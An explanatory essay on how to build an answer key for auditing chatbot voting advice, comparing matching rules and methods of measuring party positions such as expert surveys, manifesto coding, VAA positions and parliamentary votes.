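# How to tell whether an AI's party recommendation is warranted

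## What makes a party recommendation warranted

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude will often name a party when a user describes some political views and asks how to vote. Before the British local elections of May 2026, one voter in seven was open to using a chatbot to decide how to vote, and nearly 5 per cent had already done so (Erikson, 2026, *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*). One in ten Dutch citizens planned to take such advice for the parliamentary election of October 2025. Auditors have tested the advice in several countries, and some call it biased.

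Suppose a voter tells a chatbot that taxes should come down a little and that immigration rules should be stricter, and the chatbot names one party. Judging that answer requires an outside standard for which party or parties it should have named. This standard is the answer key, which computer scientists usually call ground truth. Unlike in arithmetic, someone has to build this key from measurements and a rule for combining them, and competent people build it differently.

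A recommendation is warranted if it follows from the voter's stated views, accurate party positions and a stated matching rule. This standard doesn't question the voter's views or consider whether the party is honest, well led or likely to enter government. Bias here means a departure from the answer key in a consistent direction across many voters. If a chatbot recommends a conservative party to one socialist, it has made an error, but the error may be random. The chatbot is biased if it recommends that party far more often than the key does, and does so consistently across election samples.

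Voting advice applications (VAAs), such as Wahl-O-Mat in Germany and StemWijzer and Kieskompas in the Netherlands, have matched voters to parties for about thirty years. Voters fill in a questionnaire, and the application compares their answers with party positions by a fixed rule. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) reports that where such tools exist, often between 10 and 50 per cent of voters use them. A VAA can give poor advice, but its makers usually publish the method, so a critic can find the step that went wrong. Chatbots offer no such record. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026), which checked Gemini's advice to German voters against an expert survey, notes that nobody can explain with complete certainty why the model recommends a given party to a given person.

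### The five inputs

*A normative set of criteria to increase political competence*, a philosophical critique of voting advice applications (VAAs), lists the decisions their designers cannot avoid: which issues to include, where to place the parties, how to count a disagreement and how much weight to give each issue. A chatbot's answer depends on the same decisions, though nobody has written them down. To check the advice, it helps to sort these decisions into five inputs, because an error in any one can change which party is recommended.

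A warranted party recommendation starts with the voter's views on each issue. A voting advice application (VAA) collects these through a long questionnaire (the one for the Swiss tool smartvote has up to 75 questions), while a user may give a chatbot just two sentences. In an audit, the auditor usually types in a test profile, which is an invented or borrowed set of voter views.

A recommendation also depends on weights, which set how much each issue counts for the voter. Parties give issues different weights too. A party's position is the side it takes on an issue, while salience is how much weight or space it gives the issue. Two parties can hold the same position on immigration while one of them talks about little else. VAAs handle salience for voters crudely. Wahl-O-Mat lets a user double a question's weight or drop the question, and *A normative set of criteria* reasonably asks why the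 factor should be two rather than some other number. When Berdoz and colleagues replaced smartvote's weights with values closer together, centre parties were recommended more often; values further apart helped parties on the left and right.

Party positions can come from expert surveys, manifesto coding, or self-placement. In an expert survey, political scientists place parties on numbered scales and average the scores. The best known is the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES). Manifesto coding sorts each statement in a party's programme into policy categories and counts the statements in each. In self-placement, a party gives its own answer to a policy statement. A chatbot uses whatever its training data or a web search supplies.

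The list of parties considered is easy to overlook, but a party missing from it cannot be recommended, however well it fits the voter. Atkinson and Saproza compare seven German parties, so a voter whose views are closest to those of a smaller party on the ballot still gets a recommendation for one of the seven.

Last comes the matching rule, which turns all the rest into a ranking.

### Distance and direction

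Most tools use some form of proximity rule, recommending the party closest to the voter after weighting issues by importance. *Matching voters to parties* (Wagner and Ruusuvirta, 2012) found that voting advice applications largely treat party choice as a matter of proximity, with some elements borrowed from other models. The rule doesn't specify how to measure distance.

City-block distance adds up the disagreements. Write v for the voter's position on an issue, p for the party's and w for the weight:

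D = w₁·|v₁ − p₁| + w₂·|v₂ − p₂| + … 

City-block distance adds up the gaps on each issue, just as the length of a walk on a street grid is the blocks east plus the blocks north. Each point of disagreement counts the same, whether it is the first or the fifth, and a gap on tax counts as much as an equal gap on immigration. Wahl-O-Mat uses this distance. Atkinson and Saproza use it too, but they put a minus sign in front and call the result congruence, meaning how closely a party's positions agree with those of a voter or of its voters. Perfect agreement scores zero, and any disagreement makes the score negative.

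Euclidean distance is the straight line between the two points:

D = √[ (w₁·(v₁ − p₁))² + (w₂·(v₂ − p₂))² + … ]

Squaring makes large gaps count disproportionately. A four-point gap on one issue adds 16 to the sum under the square root, while one-point gaps on four issues add 4 in total. The argument for squaring is that a voter may forgive a party many small differences more readily than one big one. This version also squares each issue's weight, so doubling a weight quadruples that issue's contribution to the sum.

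The Euclidean formula favours mild answers because they avoid large gaps, which squaring makes count for more. When Berdoz and colleagues simulated a party whose candidates all softened their answers, turning every "yes" into "rather yes", the party's presence among smartvote's recommendations rose by 207 per cent on average. Under city-block distance, the gain was 46 per cent. According to smartvote's *Voting recommendation* page, the tool used Euclidean distance until 2025 and now uses the city-block model.

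StemWijzer uses a simpler method, counting the statements on which the voter and the party give the same answer. It gives no partial credit for close answers, but this loses less information with three answer options per statement than it would on an eleven-point scale.

The directional rule starts from another idea of what a political opinion is. Rabinowitz and Macdonald (1989), in *A Directional Theory of Issue Voting*, proposed that most people have only a diffuse preference for policy to move one way, and that they differ in how strongly they feel about it. On this view a 7 on an immigration scale means "stricter, and I care somewhat", where the proximity rule takes it to mean "exactly this strict". The rule therefore needs a neutral point n, the place where someone favours neither side. Merrill and Grofman (1998), in *Conceptualizing voter choice for directional and discounting models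 of two-candidate spatial competition*, give the score as a sum of products measured from that point. With weights added it reads:

S = w₁·(v₁ − n₁)·(p₁ − n₁) + w₂·(v₂ − n₂)·(p₂ − n₂) + …

Directional scoring multiplies the voter's position by the party's and recommends the party with the highest score. The product is positive if voter and party are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides, and its size grows with the strength of either position. Lewis and King (1999), in *No Evidence on Directional vs. Proximity Voting*, illustrate how this differs from proximity scoring by placing five American senators on a single left–right line. Proximity scoring predicts that a voter slightly left of centre will like the moderate Olympia Snowe best and rank Edward Kennedy, the most liberal of the five, fourth. The same voter would rank Kennedy first under directional scoring, because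 he is furthest out on the voter's side.

Taken literally, the theory would match mild reformers with revolutionary parties, so it adds a region of acceptability, outside which parties lose support for being too extreme. Merrill and Grofman find this addition arbitrary because no data determine where the region's boundary lies, and what counts as extreme depends on where the voter stands.

The two families are closer than they look. If positions are measured from the neutral point, the squared Euclidean distance on one issue, with a minus sign, expands to

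−(v − p)² = 2vp − p² − v²

The last term is the same for every party, so it cannot affect the ranking. The first term is twice the directional score. The two rules disagree only because the proximity rule also subtracts p², which penalises a party for its distance from the centre.

Lewis and King examined two camps that had used the same 1989 Norwegian election study and reached opposite conclusions about whether voters follow the proximity or the directional rule. The camps differed over assumptions that the data could not test, such as whether to use each respondent's own placement of a party or the average placement across all respondents. Lewis and King's own regression, over seven parties and six issues, matched neither theory cleanly. Merrill and Grofman report that most later studies found a significant proximity component, which is some reason to treat proximity as the default but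 hardly a reason to call directional advice wrong. *A normative set of criteria* questions whether one rule should cover every issue, since direction may suit moral questions such as gay rights and distance may suit taxes.

### One voter, two parties

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Positions on tax and immigration are scored from 0 to 10. On tax, 10 means much lower taxes and fewer public services. On immigration, 10 means the strictest rules. The voter is at (6, 7). Party A is at (4, 5), near the middle on both issues. Party B is at (6, 10), which matches the voter on tax but is the strictest possible position on immigration.

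With equal weights, the city-block distance is 2 + 2 = 4 to A and 0 + 3 = 3 to B, so the voter should get B. For the same voter and parties, the Euclidean distance is √(4 + 4) = 2.83 to A and still 3 to B, so the voter should get A. The table adds three other small changes, each made separately.

| Calculation | Distance to A | Distance to B | Party named |
|---|---|---|---|
| City-block, equal weights | 4 | 3 | B |
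| Euclidean, equal weights | 2.83 | 3 | A |
| City-block, immigration counts three times | 8 | 9 | A |
| City-block, a second source places A at (5, 6) | 2 | 3 | A |
| City-block, the voter answers 6 on immigration instead of 7 | 3 | 4 | A |

In the third row, caring more about immigration moves the recommendation away from B, the strictest party, even though this voter wants stricter rules. Under proximity scoring, a heavier weight on immigration counts against B more because B is three points from the voter on that issue and A is only two.

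The directional rule favours B for the same voter. With 5 as the neutral point on both scales, the voter is at (1, 2), A at (−1, 0) and B at (1, 5). A scores −1 + 0 = −1 and B scores 1 + 10 = 11. Tripling the weight of immigration now helps B, raising its score to 31 while A's stays at −1. Merrill and Grofman also describe a mixed rule that blends the directional score with squared distance. It recommends B for this voter unless proximity makes up more than 96 per cent of the blend.

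The list of parties also matters. A party C at (7, 7) would be one point from the voter by either distance, closer than A or B. A chatbot with no information about C would therefore give unwarranted advice under any proximity rule, even if it did everything else correctly.

Leaving C aside, it would be odd to mark a chatbot wrong for recommending either A or B. Both belong to this voter's defensible set, which contains all the parties that fit the voter equally well, or so nearly equally that the measurements can't separate them. A party at (1, 2), which wants high taxes and open borders, is outside the set. It comes last in every calculation above, so a chatbot that recommended it would be wrong under any answer key.

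The choice of matching rule still changes the advice in real questionnaires, which have many more issues. Louwerse and Rosema (2014), in *The design effects of voting advice applications*, recalculated StemWijzer's advice from its users' actual answers and found that a majority would have received different advice under another spatial model. Berdoz and colleagues made a similar comparison using the answers of some 486,000 smartvote users in the 2023 Swiss election. The Centre received 21.9 per cent of the top recommendations under Euclidean distance, 19.7 per cent under city-block distance and 16.1 per cent when the rule counted identical answers. The Greens' share rose from 12.3 to 14.2 to 16.5 per cent under the same three rules. An auditor who treated any one of these rules as correct would have found the other two consistently biased across hundreds of thousands of voters.

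### A model's leaning, its knowledge and its advice

Audits of political bias in chatbots often run together questions that need separate tests.

One question is whether the model's own answers lean towards a party, which researchers test by asking it political questions. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, had 31 models vote on bills from the US Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer a national voter survey, then placed them on the same scales as the legislators, judges and voters. On the main partisan dimension, the models fell between the parties when compared with legislators and closer to the Democrats when compared with voters. Individual models also took positions more liberal than those of strong Democrats on one topic and more conservative than those of strong Republicans on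 another, so an average near the middle could hide extreme positions on individual topics.

Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the phrase "political bias" because bias, in statistics, is the gap between an estimate and the truth, and political neutrality has no agreed definition that could serve as the truth. This is a good reason not to call a model's opinions biased, but it applies less to voting advice, where an answer key can stand in for the truth if the auditor says what the key is.

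The auditor separately tests whether the model states the parties' positions accurately, by asking for them and comparing the replies with an expert survey, coded manifestos or the parties' own answers. Accurate answers do not guarantee good advice, since Erikson writes that chatbots are somewhat reliable at identifying a party's position but less consistent at matching positions to ideologies.

A third kind of test checks whether the advice fits the voter. Researchers give the model a voter's profile and compare the party it names with the answer key. This needs a separate test because a model could answer every policy question like a committed Green and still direct a conservative to the right conservative party, or recite every manifesto correctly and still ignore the voter's stated priorities.

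Suppose, in the invented case, that the key uses city-block distance with A at (4, 5), so its recommendation is B. A chatbot applies the same rule but places A at (5, 6). It will recommend A, and across many similar voters it will consistently recommend A too often, which is bias in the advice by the definition above. The cause is a factual error rather than a preference for A, and correcting the position would remove the bias. Using its own weights or directional matching could produce a similar pattern, so a count of recommendations cannot identify the cause. Atkinson and Saproza list all three as possible reasons why Gemini's advice departed from their key.

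Whether a chatbot influences its users is a separate question. In an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, voters who discussed political issues with a chatbot became up to 5 percentage points more likely to express the chatbot's preference. This finding is about changes in voters' views, the first of the five inputs, and not about whether a party fits those views.

### Why the vote a person cast is a poor answer key

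Surveys record how people voted or which party they prefer, and that party can be treated as the correct answer when checking a recommendation. This method requires no measurement of party positions and no rule for matching people to parties. Researchers who test voting advice applications (VAAs) commonly use it, reporting the share of users whose top recommendation is the party they already preferred.

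However, people also vote for reasons other than policy. *A normative set of criteria* names party loyalty, charismatic leaders and social cues. Atkinson and Saproza give German examples: the Free Democrats' reputation suffered from their time in an unpopular coalition, and some voters may avoid the far-right AfD because of its stigma. A chatbot given only a voter's views on taxes and immigration cannot be faulted for missing such reasons. Some respondents, probably AfD voters in particular, may also misreport their vote.

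Even people who vote purely on policy can be mistaken about where the parties stand. Berdoz and colleagues observe that checking a recommendation against a voter's preferred party assumes the voter already knows which party represents them best. A voter who knew that would have little use for advice. A tool that always returned the party its users expected would score 100 per cent without teaching them anything.

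A recommendation can also match a user's vote without drawing on the user's answers. *A normative set of criteria* replicates EU-Vox, a VAA from the 2014 European election, in Spain, and looks only at users who seemed to vote on issues. The tool named their preferred party about 25 per cent of the time. A dummy procedure that ignored the answers and gave everyone the most popular party was right 28 per cent of the time. This casts at least as much doubt on agreement with the vote as a measure as it does on the tool, which the paper faults, because a chatbot could do well on that measure by knowing the opinion polls.

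Checking recommendations against the party users already prefer also helps little in choosing between matching rules. In the Swiss data, Euclidean distance matched 41.0 per cent of users to their preferred party and city-block distance matched 41.8 per cent. This difference is too small to show which rule is better, although the two rules distributed their recommendations differently among the parties.

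Comparing totals with the election result is worse, because the people who ask for advice differ from the electorate. The Swiss People's Party won 27.9 per cent of the vote in 2023, but only 9.8 per cent of the smartvote users who stated a preference named it. A tool that matched each of those users perfectly would seem to recommend the country's largest party too rarely if judged against the national result.

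The recorded vote can still serve as a point of comparison. Atkinson and Saproza ask whether the party a chatbot recommends is closer to the voter's stated views than the party the voter chose. The answer depends on party positions and a distance formula, so this comparison still needs an answer key. *A normative set of criteria* suggests changing the survey question to ask which party respondents would vote for if they based their vote solely on the parties' policy positions. That would remove loyalty and leaders from the comparison, at least for respondents able to set them aside, but it would not correct their mistakes about the parties.

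## How political scientists measure party positions

Every answer key except the recorded vote requires an estimate of where each party stands. In the invented example of one voter and two parties, moving party A by one point on each scale changed the correct recommendation. An error of that size is easy to make, because nobody can observe a party's position directly. Political scientists infer it from experts' opinions, the party's programme, its answers to a questionnaire or its votes in parliament.

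### Expert surveys

The Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES) has appeared every three to five years since 1999. *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest wave, in which 609 political scientists rated the positions of 279 parties in 31 countries between October and December 2024. The experts, an average of about twenty per country, specialise in parties and European integration, and each rates the parties of their own country. They judge the position of the party's leadership, which may differ from that of its members or voters.

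The averages depend on which experts reply. For the 2019 wave, the organisers contacted 1,803 experts and received 421 completed surveys, a response rate of 23.3 per cent. Bakker, Hooghe and colleagues warn in their codebook, *2019 Chapel Hill Expert Survey* (2020), that only two of these surveys came from Luxembourg, two from Cyprus and five from Iceland. In 2024, the organisers left Luxembourg out because too few experts had answered.

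*Chapel Hill Expert Survey trend file, 1999-2019* (Jolly, Bakker and colleagues, 2022) gives the wording of the main scales. The economic scale runs from 0 (extreme left), where parties want government to play an active role in the economy, to 10 (extreme right), where they want it to do less. A second scale, GAL-TAN, runs from green, alternative and libertarian (0) to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist (10), and covers matters such as abortion and same-sex marriage. Experts rate support for European integration from 1 to 7. Since 2006 they have also placed parties on narrower subjects, including immigration, deregulation and the environment. An auditor who combines these scales has to convert them to a common range first. Otherwise a disagreement about Europe can add at most 6 to a city-block distance, while one about the economy can add 10.

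Separate scales for economics and culture matter because a party can be left-wing on one and right-wing on the other. Rovny and colleagues describe Germany's Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht as a far-left party with far-right positions on culture. They also find that radical right parties have diverged on economics: Vox in Spain and the AfD in Germany are clearly on the right, while the French Rassemblement National takes vaguely centre-left positions. A party's family is therefore a poor guide to its tax policy. Labels based on a single overall scale lose even more detail. Pew Research Center, in *NATO Gets High Marks From Member States*, counts parties below 4.5 as left and above 5.5 as right, so a party that moves from 4.4 to 4.6 no longer counts as left. The results of an audit that reports how often a chatbot recommends "left-wing parties" depend on cut-offs like these.

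Most users of CHES work with the mean of the experts' placements, which can hide disagreement among them. In *When Experts Disagree*, Lindstädt, Proksch and Slapin (2018) looked at the individual answers. France's Front National (now the Rassemblement National) and Poland's Civic Platform had similar averages on the economic scale, a little right of centre. The Polish experts largely agreed with one another, but the French experts used almost the whole scale. One group placed the Front National at about 2 or 3 and another between 8 and 10, so the average fell where the fewest experts had placed it. Experts who regard state intervention and subsidies as left-wing can read such a party's programme quite differently from their colleagues, and neither reading is simply wrong.

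Lindstädt and colleagues write expert i's score for a party as

xᵢ = αᵢ + βᵢγ + εᵢ

Here γ is the party's true position. The shift αᵢ is positive for an expert who places every party too far right, the stretch βᵢ is large for one who spreads the parties widely, and εᵢ is noise. Errors can also be lopsided at the end of the scale. If a party's true position is 10, the maximum, experts can only err downwards. If five experts answer 10, 10, 10, 9 and 6, the mean is 9, although three of them gave the right answer, and the median is 10.

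In simulations with 100 invented parties, Lindstädt and colleagues found that the mean of experts' placements consistently drew extreme parties towards the centre. Consulting twenty experts instead of five reduced the noise but not this distortion. The median recovered the true positions almost perfectly, though it too was less accurate when some experts placed extreme parties on the opposite side of the scale. In real data from the CHES waves between 1999 and 2010, replacing the mean with the median or the most common answer changed the order of at least two parties in 20 to 50 per cent of countries, depending on the wave and the scale. More complex statistical models estimate how much each expert shifts and stretches the scale. According to *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys*, these models do about as well as the mean when experts make small errors and better when the errors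 are large.

The spread among the experts is a rough measure of uncertainty, but it is a mistake to turn it into a standard error that shrinks as experts are added. If placements have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of their mean is 0.9 with five experts and 0.45 with twenty. Lindstädt and colleagues object that this only makes the average opinion more certain. It doesn't show that the opinion is right, and the experts aren't a random sample anyway. Ecker, Jenny and colleagues (2022), in *How and why party position estimates from manifestos, expert, and party elite surveys diverge*, compared expert scores with where members of parliament placed themselves and found that disagreement among experts mattered more than their number.

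An auditor can test how that disagreement among experts affects the recommendation by repeatedly drawing a new panel at random from the experts' answers, allowing repeats, then recalculating the party positions and running the matching rule again. If party A ranks first in 550 of 1,000 runs and party B in 450, both belong in the defensible set. Lindstädt and colleagues applied this kind of resampling to a published finding about how citizens notice parties' shifts on Europe. When they used medians instead of means, the estimated effect fell to 57 per cent of its original size and was no longer statistically significant.

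Resampling cannot reveal a mistake that most of the experts share. *Three sides of the same coin* (Ferreira da Silva, Reiljan and colleagues, 2023) lists several such mistakes from the literature. Experts may confuse what a party wants with what it did in office, let their own preferences affect their judgement, or keep giving a party its old score after it has moved. But they can also consider speeches, interviews and internal quarrels that never appear in official documents.

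### Manifesto coding

The Manifesto Project, formerly the Comparative Manifesto Project, covers party programmes back to 1945. A trained coder divides each programme into quasi-sentences, which make one point each, and assigns them to categories on a fixed list. "We will cut income tax and hire more police" contains two quasi-sentences, one on tax and one on policing. The coder decides only what each quasi-sentence is about and, for many categories, whether it is for or against. The party's score is calculated from the number of quasi-sentences in each category rather than assigned directly.

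Let R be the number of quasi-sentences in categories that the researchers regard as right-wing, L the number in left-wing categories and N the number in the whole programme. The project's traditional left–right score is

(R − L)/N

Lowe, Benoit and colleagues (2011), in *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts*, proposed a logit scale instead, which uses the natural logarithm:

log((R + 0.5)/(L + 0.5))

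Suppose a programme has 200 quasi-sentences, of which 30 are right-wing and 10 are left-wing. The traditional score is (30 − 10)/200, or 10 per cent, and the logit score is log(30.5/10.5), or 1.07. If the party adds 200 quasi-sentences on subjects that belong to neither side, the traditional score drops to (30 − 10)/400, or 5 per cent, while the logit score stays at 1.07. The party has moved halfway to the centre by the traditional score, even though its programme still contains all the same left-wing and right-wing statements.

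The traditional score is defensible if parties compete mainly through what they choose to talk about, since a party that gives less of its programme to left–right disputes is then, in a sense, less engaged on either side. But this mixes position with salience, and an answer key needs them separately. Both can be calculated from the same counts. In the example, the share of the programme on left–right matters falls from 20 per cent (40/200) to 10 per cent (40/400), while the logit score stays the same because the balance between the sides has not changed.

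The added 0.5 prevents division by zero when a programme has no left-wing statements, and it also moves scores from very short texts closer to zero. Three right-wing statements and one left-wing statement give 0.85, while 30 and 10 give 1.07, although the ratio is the same. Ecker and colleagues call the logit scale the de facto standard in research on party positions. They also use it for single subjects, by comparing statements for and against European integration.

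The logit scale has no fixed ends, which is a drawback for anyone matching parties with voters. Ecker and colleagues convert it to a range from 0 to 100, using the most extreme scores in their data as the endpoints. A party whose programme stays the same can therefore get a different converted score when a more extreme party enters the data.

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite tests that found fairly low agreement between Manifesto Project coders, including experienced ones, on how to classify statements. Coding errors distort scores most for parties far from the centre. If a programme of 200 quasi-sentences has 40 right-wing statements and no left-wing ones, and a coder codes four of the 40 as left-wing, the traditional score drops from 20 to 16 per cent and the logit score from 4.39 to 2.09. In a balanced programme, with 20 statements on each side, the same error rate in both directions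 cancels out and the score stays at zero. Consistent with this, Ecker and colleagues found that manifesto scores placed parties substantially closer to the centre than the other sources did.

Chance also affects the scores, since a party could have expressed the same policy in a slightly different text. Benoit, Laver and Mikhaylov (2009), in *Treating Words as Data with Error*, estimated the resulting error for more than 3,000 programmes by resampling the coded quasi-sentences and recalculating the scores. For the example with 30 right-wing and 10 left-wing statements, resampling would give logit scores from about 0.4 to 1.9 in 95 per cent of draws. That range runs from about one and a half right-wing statements for every left-wing one to about six and a half, so the two decimal places in the example's score of 1.07 greatly overstate its precision.

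When there is no manifesto to code, the project's researchers use a general party programme, the joint manifesto of an alliance or a leading candidate's speeches. If they find none of these, they interpolate from other elections. Benoit, Laver and colleagues (2012), in *How to scale coded text units without bias*, warn that coding such texts as if they were election manifestos causes serious error, and recommend the logit scale as an immediate improvement. The improvement is only partial, as the pull towards the centre remained when Ecker and colleagues allowed for alternative documents.

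Even a perfectly coded manifesto may not fully reflect a party's positions, because the party wrote it to win votes. The party can leave out an awkward policy, or settle an internal quarrel with a vague sentence that both factions accept. However, anyone can check the coding against the text, which is impossible with an expert's private judgement.

### Positions in voting advice applications

A voting advice application (VAA) needs each party's position on specific policy statements. For example, euandi, a Europe-wide VAA from the European University Institute, included a statement that asylum seekers should be distributed among EU member states through mandatory relocation. Its makers placed every party on a five-point scale from complete disagreement to complete agreement, or recorded that it had no opinion.

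The simplest way to find a party's position is to ask the party, as the makers of Wahl-O-Mat do. This gives the party's official answer to the exact question voters see, and it needs no coder. But a party can choose the answer that will win it more recommendations, and the method gives no position for parties that don't respond.

Researchers can answer for a party themselves, using manifestos, press coverage and voting records. This keeps the party's self-interest out of the answers, but the researchers have to decide what a vague promise implies for a precise statement. Another euandi statement was that government spending should fall in order to lower taxes. None of the answer options fits well for a party that wants lower taxes and would borrow to pay for them, so two careful coders could easily disagree about which one to choose.

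In 2006, the makers of the Dutch voting advice application Kieskompas introduced a procedure that combines parties' own answers with expert judgement, and euandi's makers adopted it. As Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe it, the researchers send each party the statements in its country's main language. The party enters its position on each and supplies supporting documents, while a national team of experts makes its own judgement. The team then compares the two sets of answers and asks the party for more evidence where they differ. If the two sides agree, that position goes into the tool. If the party doesn't reply or the disagreement persists, the experts decide alone.

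National teams often had to place parties without the parties' help. For the 2009 European election, 39.5 per cent of parties cooperated. The figure rose to 55.0 per cent in 2014 and was 54.3 per cent in 2019, when it ranged from 60.4 per cent in Western Europe to 44.4 per cent in Central and Eastern Europe. The 2019 VAA therefore combined two rather different kinds of measurement, since the teams placed almost half the parties without their help.

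The teams were also small, with 137 experts for 274 parties in 2019. CHES is strong because many experts judge the same party separately, while the Kieskompas procedure depends on a few people working from documents. They agree on one answer per statement, which is convenient for a voter, but without a spread of answers an auditor can't tell which statements the experts found difficult to answer.

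### Votes in parliament

Voting records are the only one of these sources that shows what a party did when it had to decide. A researcher can make a table with a row for each party and a column for each motion, and enter 1 for a vote in favour and −1 for a vote against. The share of motions on which two parties voted alike measures how close they are. Nobody has to judge a party's ideology, though the researcher still decides which votes to include and how to treat abstentions.

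Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, built tables of parliamentary votes to compare language models with parties in three countries. They collected 2,701 Dutch motions with the votes of 15 parties, 10,584 Norwegian motions with nine parties and 2,480 Spanish initiatives with ten. For Spain, they reduced more than 270,000 individual votes to each party's majority position. When the Dutch parties GroenLinks and PvdA had voted differently before they merged, Chen and colleagues entered a zero for the combined party.

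They gave each model the part of the motion that proposes action, without the persuasive preamble, and told it to answer only "for" or "against", or, for Spain, to abstain if it chose. Each model's answers became one more row in the table. All the models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, were small or are now old. They agreed most often with left-wing and green parties and least often with right-wing conservative and far-right parties. This tested the models' own leanings, and none of them was advising a voter.

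Chen and colleagues also converted votes into CHES positions. They used partial least squares regression, which finds the combinations of votes that vary most closely with the experts' scores for the parties. To test the conversion, they left out one party at a time and predicted its scores from its votes. The predictions accounted for between 81 and 97 per cent of the variation in the two CHES scales. They then applied the conversion to the models. In the Dutch case, the models scored between 4 and 6 on economics and about 5 or 6 on GAL-TAN, well away from the progressive parties at 1 or 2. The two results are compatible, because a model can agree with the progressive parties more often than with any others and still disagree with them on enough motions to score near the middle.

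The main weakness of votes as a measure of policy is that coalition parties agree on a programme and usually vote down proposals that conflict with it. A junior partner that wants a higher minimum wage may vote against an opposition motion to raise it because the coalition agreement sets aside no money for this. It then gets the same −1 in the table as a party that opposes minimum wages on principle. Opposition parties, by contrast, can support popular motions that they will never have to pay for. As a result, coalition partners look more alike than they are, and a party can seem to change its policies when it enters government.

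The divide between government and opposition affects how far one can trust the agreement figures for language models. Several of the Dutch parties the models agreed with most, such as the SP and the Party for the Animals, were in opposition from 2022 through 2024. A model that habitually answers "for" would tend to agree with whichever parties supported the most motions, whatever their policies. But opposition can't be the whole explanation, because the far-right Forum voor Democratie was also in opposition throughout and was among the parties the models agreed with least. Tying the votes to CHES scores should reduce the problem, because votes that separate government from opposition then receive less weight unless they also follow the experts' placements.

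### What each method can supply to an audit

To check advice given to voters, an auditor needs to know where every party they could choose stands, at the time of the election, on the issues they raise. These positions also need to be on a scale that can measure the voters' own views. None of the four methods meets all these needs.

| Method | Concrete issues | Small and new parties | Up-to-date positions | Scale shared with voters |
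|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | Broad scales and some policy areas | Often included, with larger errors | Only as recent as the last wave | Yes, if a voter survey uses the same questions |
| Manifesto coding | Only as fine as the categories | Any party with a programme, but short texts give few counts | New text at each election | No |
| VAA positions | Yes | Every party the makers include | Collected for the election | Yes |
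| Parliamentary votes | Yes, if the issue came to a vote | Only parties with seats | Up to the latest vote | Only if voters judge the same motions |

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that asylum seekers should be allowed to work. A VAA may have a statement on this, and parliament may have voted on it, but an auditor using CHES has to use the general immigration scale. The Manifesto Project's categories can be even coarser. Gatti (2026) notes in *Measuring Issue Congruence in Western Europe* that researchers on immigration have had to rely on two categories, positive and negative mentions of multiculturalism. If a party welcomed foreign workers but wanted newcomers to adopt the national culture, these categories would record only the second view. Specialised surveys help on some subjects. For example, the *Environmental Politics Expert Survey* collected judgements from 285 experts in 25 countries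 on several environmental scales in the summer of 2024.

Small parties are hard to place with any method. Gatti reports that expert errors are largest for parties that are new, small or outside government, because the media cover them less and they change position more readily. They also tend to publish shorter manifestos. Euandi included any party with a seat in the European Parliament or at least 1 per cent in the polls, a generous threshold that still leaves some parties on the ballot without a position. A party that has yet to win a seat has no parliamentary voting record. Chen and colleagues could cover the new Dutch party NSC only by assigning it the earlier votes of its founder, Pieter Omtzigt.

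VAAs and manifestos are more current than expert surveys because researchers and parties prepare them for the election itself. Experts had completed the 2024 CHES ten months before the Dutch election of October 2025. A national expert survey can be closer to the vote. *Release of the 2024 BES Expert Survey* (Fieldhouse, 2024) reports that 137 academics at British universities placed the main parties between June and August 2024, around the July general election, with a response rate of 57 per cent.

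Auditors most easily overlook the need to measure voters and parties on the same scale. Since 2014 the European Election Study, a survey of voters after each European election, has included questions with the same wording as CHES, and the *European Parliament Election Study 2024, Voter Study* continues this. An auditor can therefore use a real respondent's answers as a test profile and measure the distance to each party directly. Manifesto scores don't allow this, because a voter's 7 out of 10 on immigration doesn't correspond to any ratio of sentences.

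Voters and experts may use a scale differently even when they answer identical questions. Gatti explains that voters tend to place themselves near the middle, because moderation sounds reasonable, while experts readily place parties at the ends. Suppose a voter whom an expert would place at 9 on immigration answers 7. A proximity rule then matches this voter with a party at 7, even though a party at 9 fits better. The resulting answer key favours moderate parties, and a chatbot that recommended the party at 9 would lose marks for correct advice. VAAs reduce this risk because parties and voters respond to the same sentence with the same options, although a party official and a first-time voter may still understand "tend to agree" differently.

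## Western Europe, 2014: how far three measurements disagree

The choice of method for locating parties matters mainly when the methods give different results. Gatti tested three methods on the 2014 European Parliament election: the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES), the voting advice application (VAA) euandi, and manifesto coding. The coded manifestos came from the Euromanifesto project, which covers parties' programmes for European elections.

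### Sixty parties and their voters

Gatti compared the sources through congruence, here the average gap between a party and its own supporters on one issue:

congruence = (1/N) · Σ (P − Cᵢ)

P is the party's position, Cᵢ is the position of supporter i, and N is the number of supporters. All positions run from 0 to 1, with higher values for more market-liberal or culturally conservative views. If a party is at 0.7 and its three supporters are at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the score is 0.1, so the party is slightly to the right of its supporters. If another source places the same party at 0.55, the score is −0.05, and the party seems to be to their left. A party at 0.5 scores zero even if half its supporters are at 0 and the other half at 1, so a score of zero doesn't prove agreement.

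Gatti calculated three sets of scores for 60 parties in 12 countries. Two sets used the same voters, from the 2014 European Election Study, one with CHES party positions and the other with Euromanifesto positions. The third set came entirely from euandi, where users and parties responded to identical statements. Gatti left out parties with fewer than 30 supporters in either group of voters, which probably removed many of the small parties that are hardest to place.

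The table gives the correlations between the sets of congruence scores. They are not correlations between the party positions themselves.

| Issue | CHES and euandi | CHES and manifestos | euandi and manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | 0.56 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| EU integration | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Gender issues | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Environment | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
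| All five pooled | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

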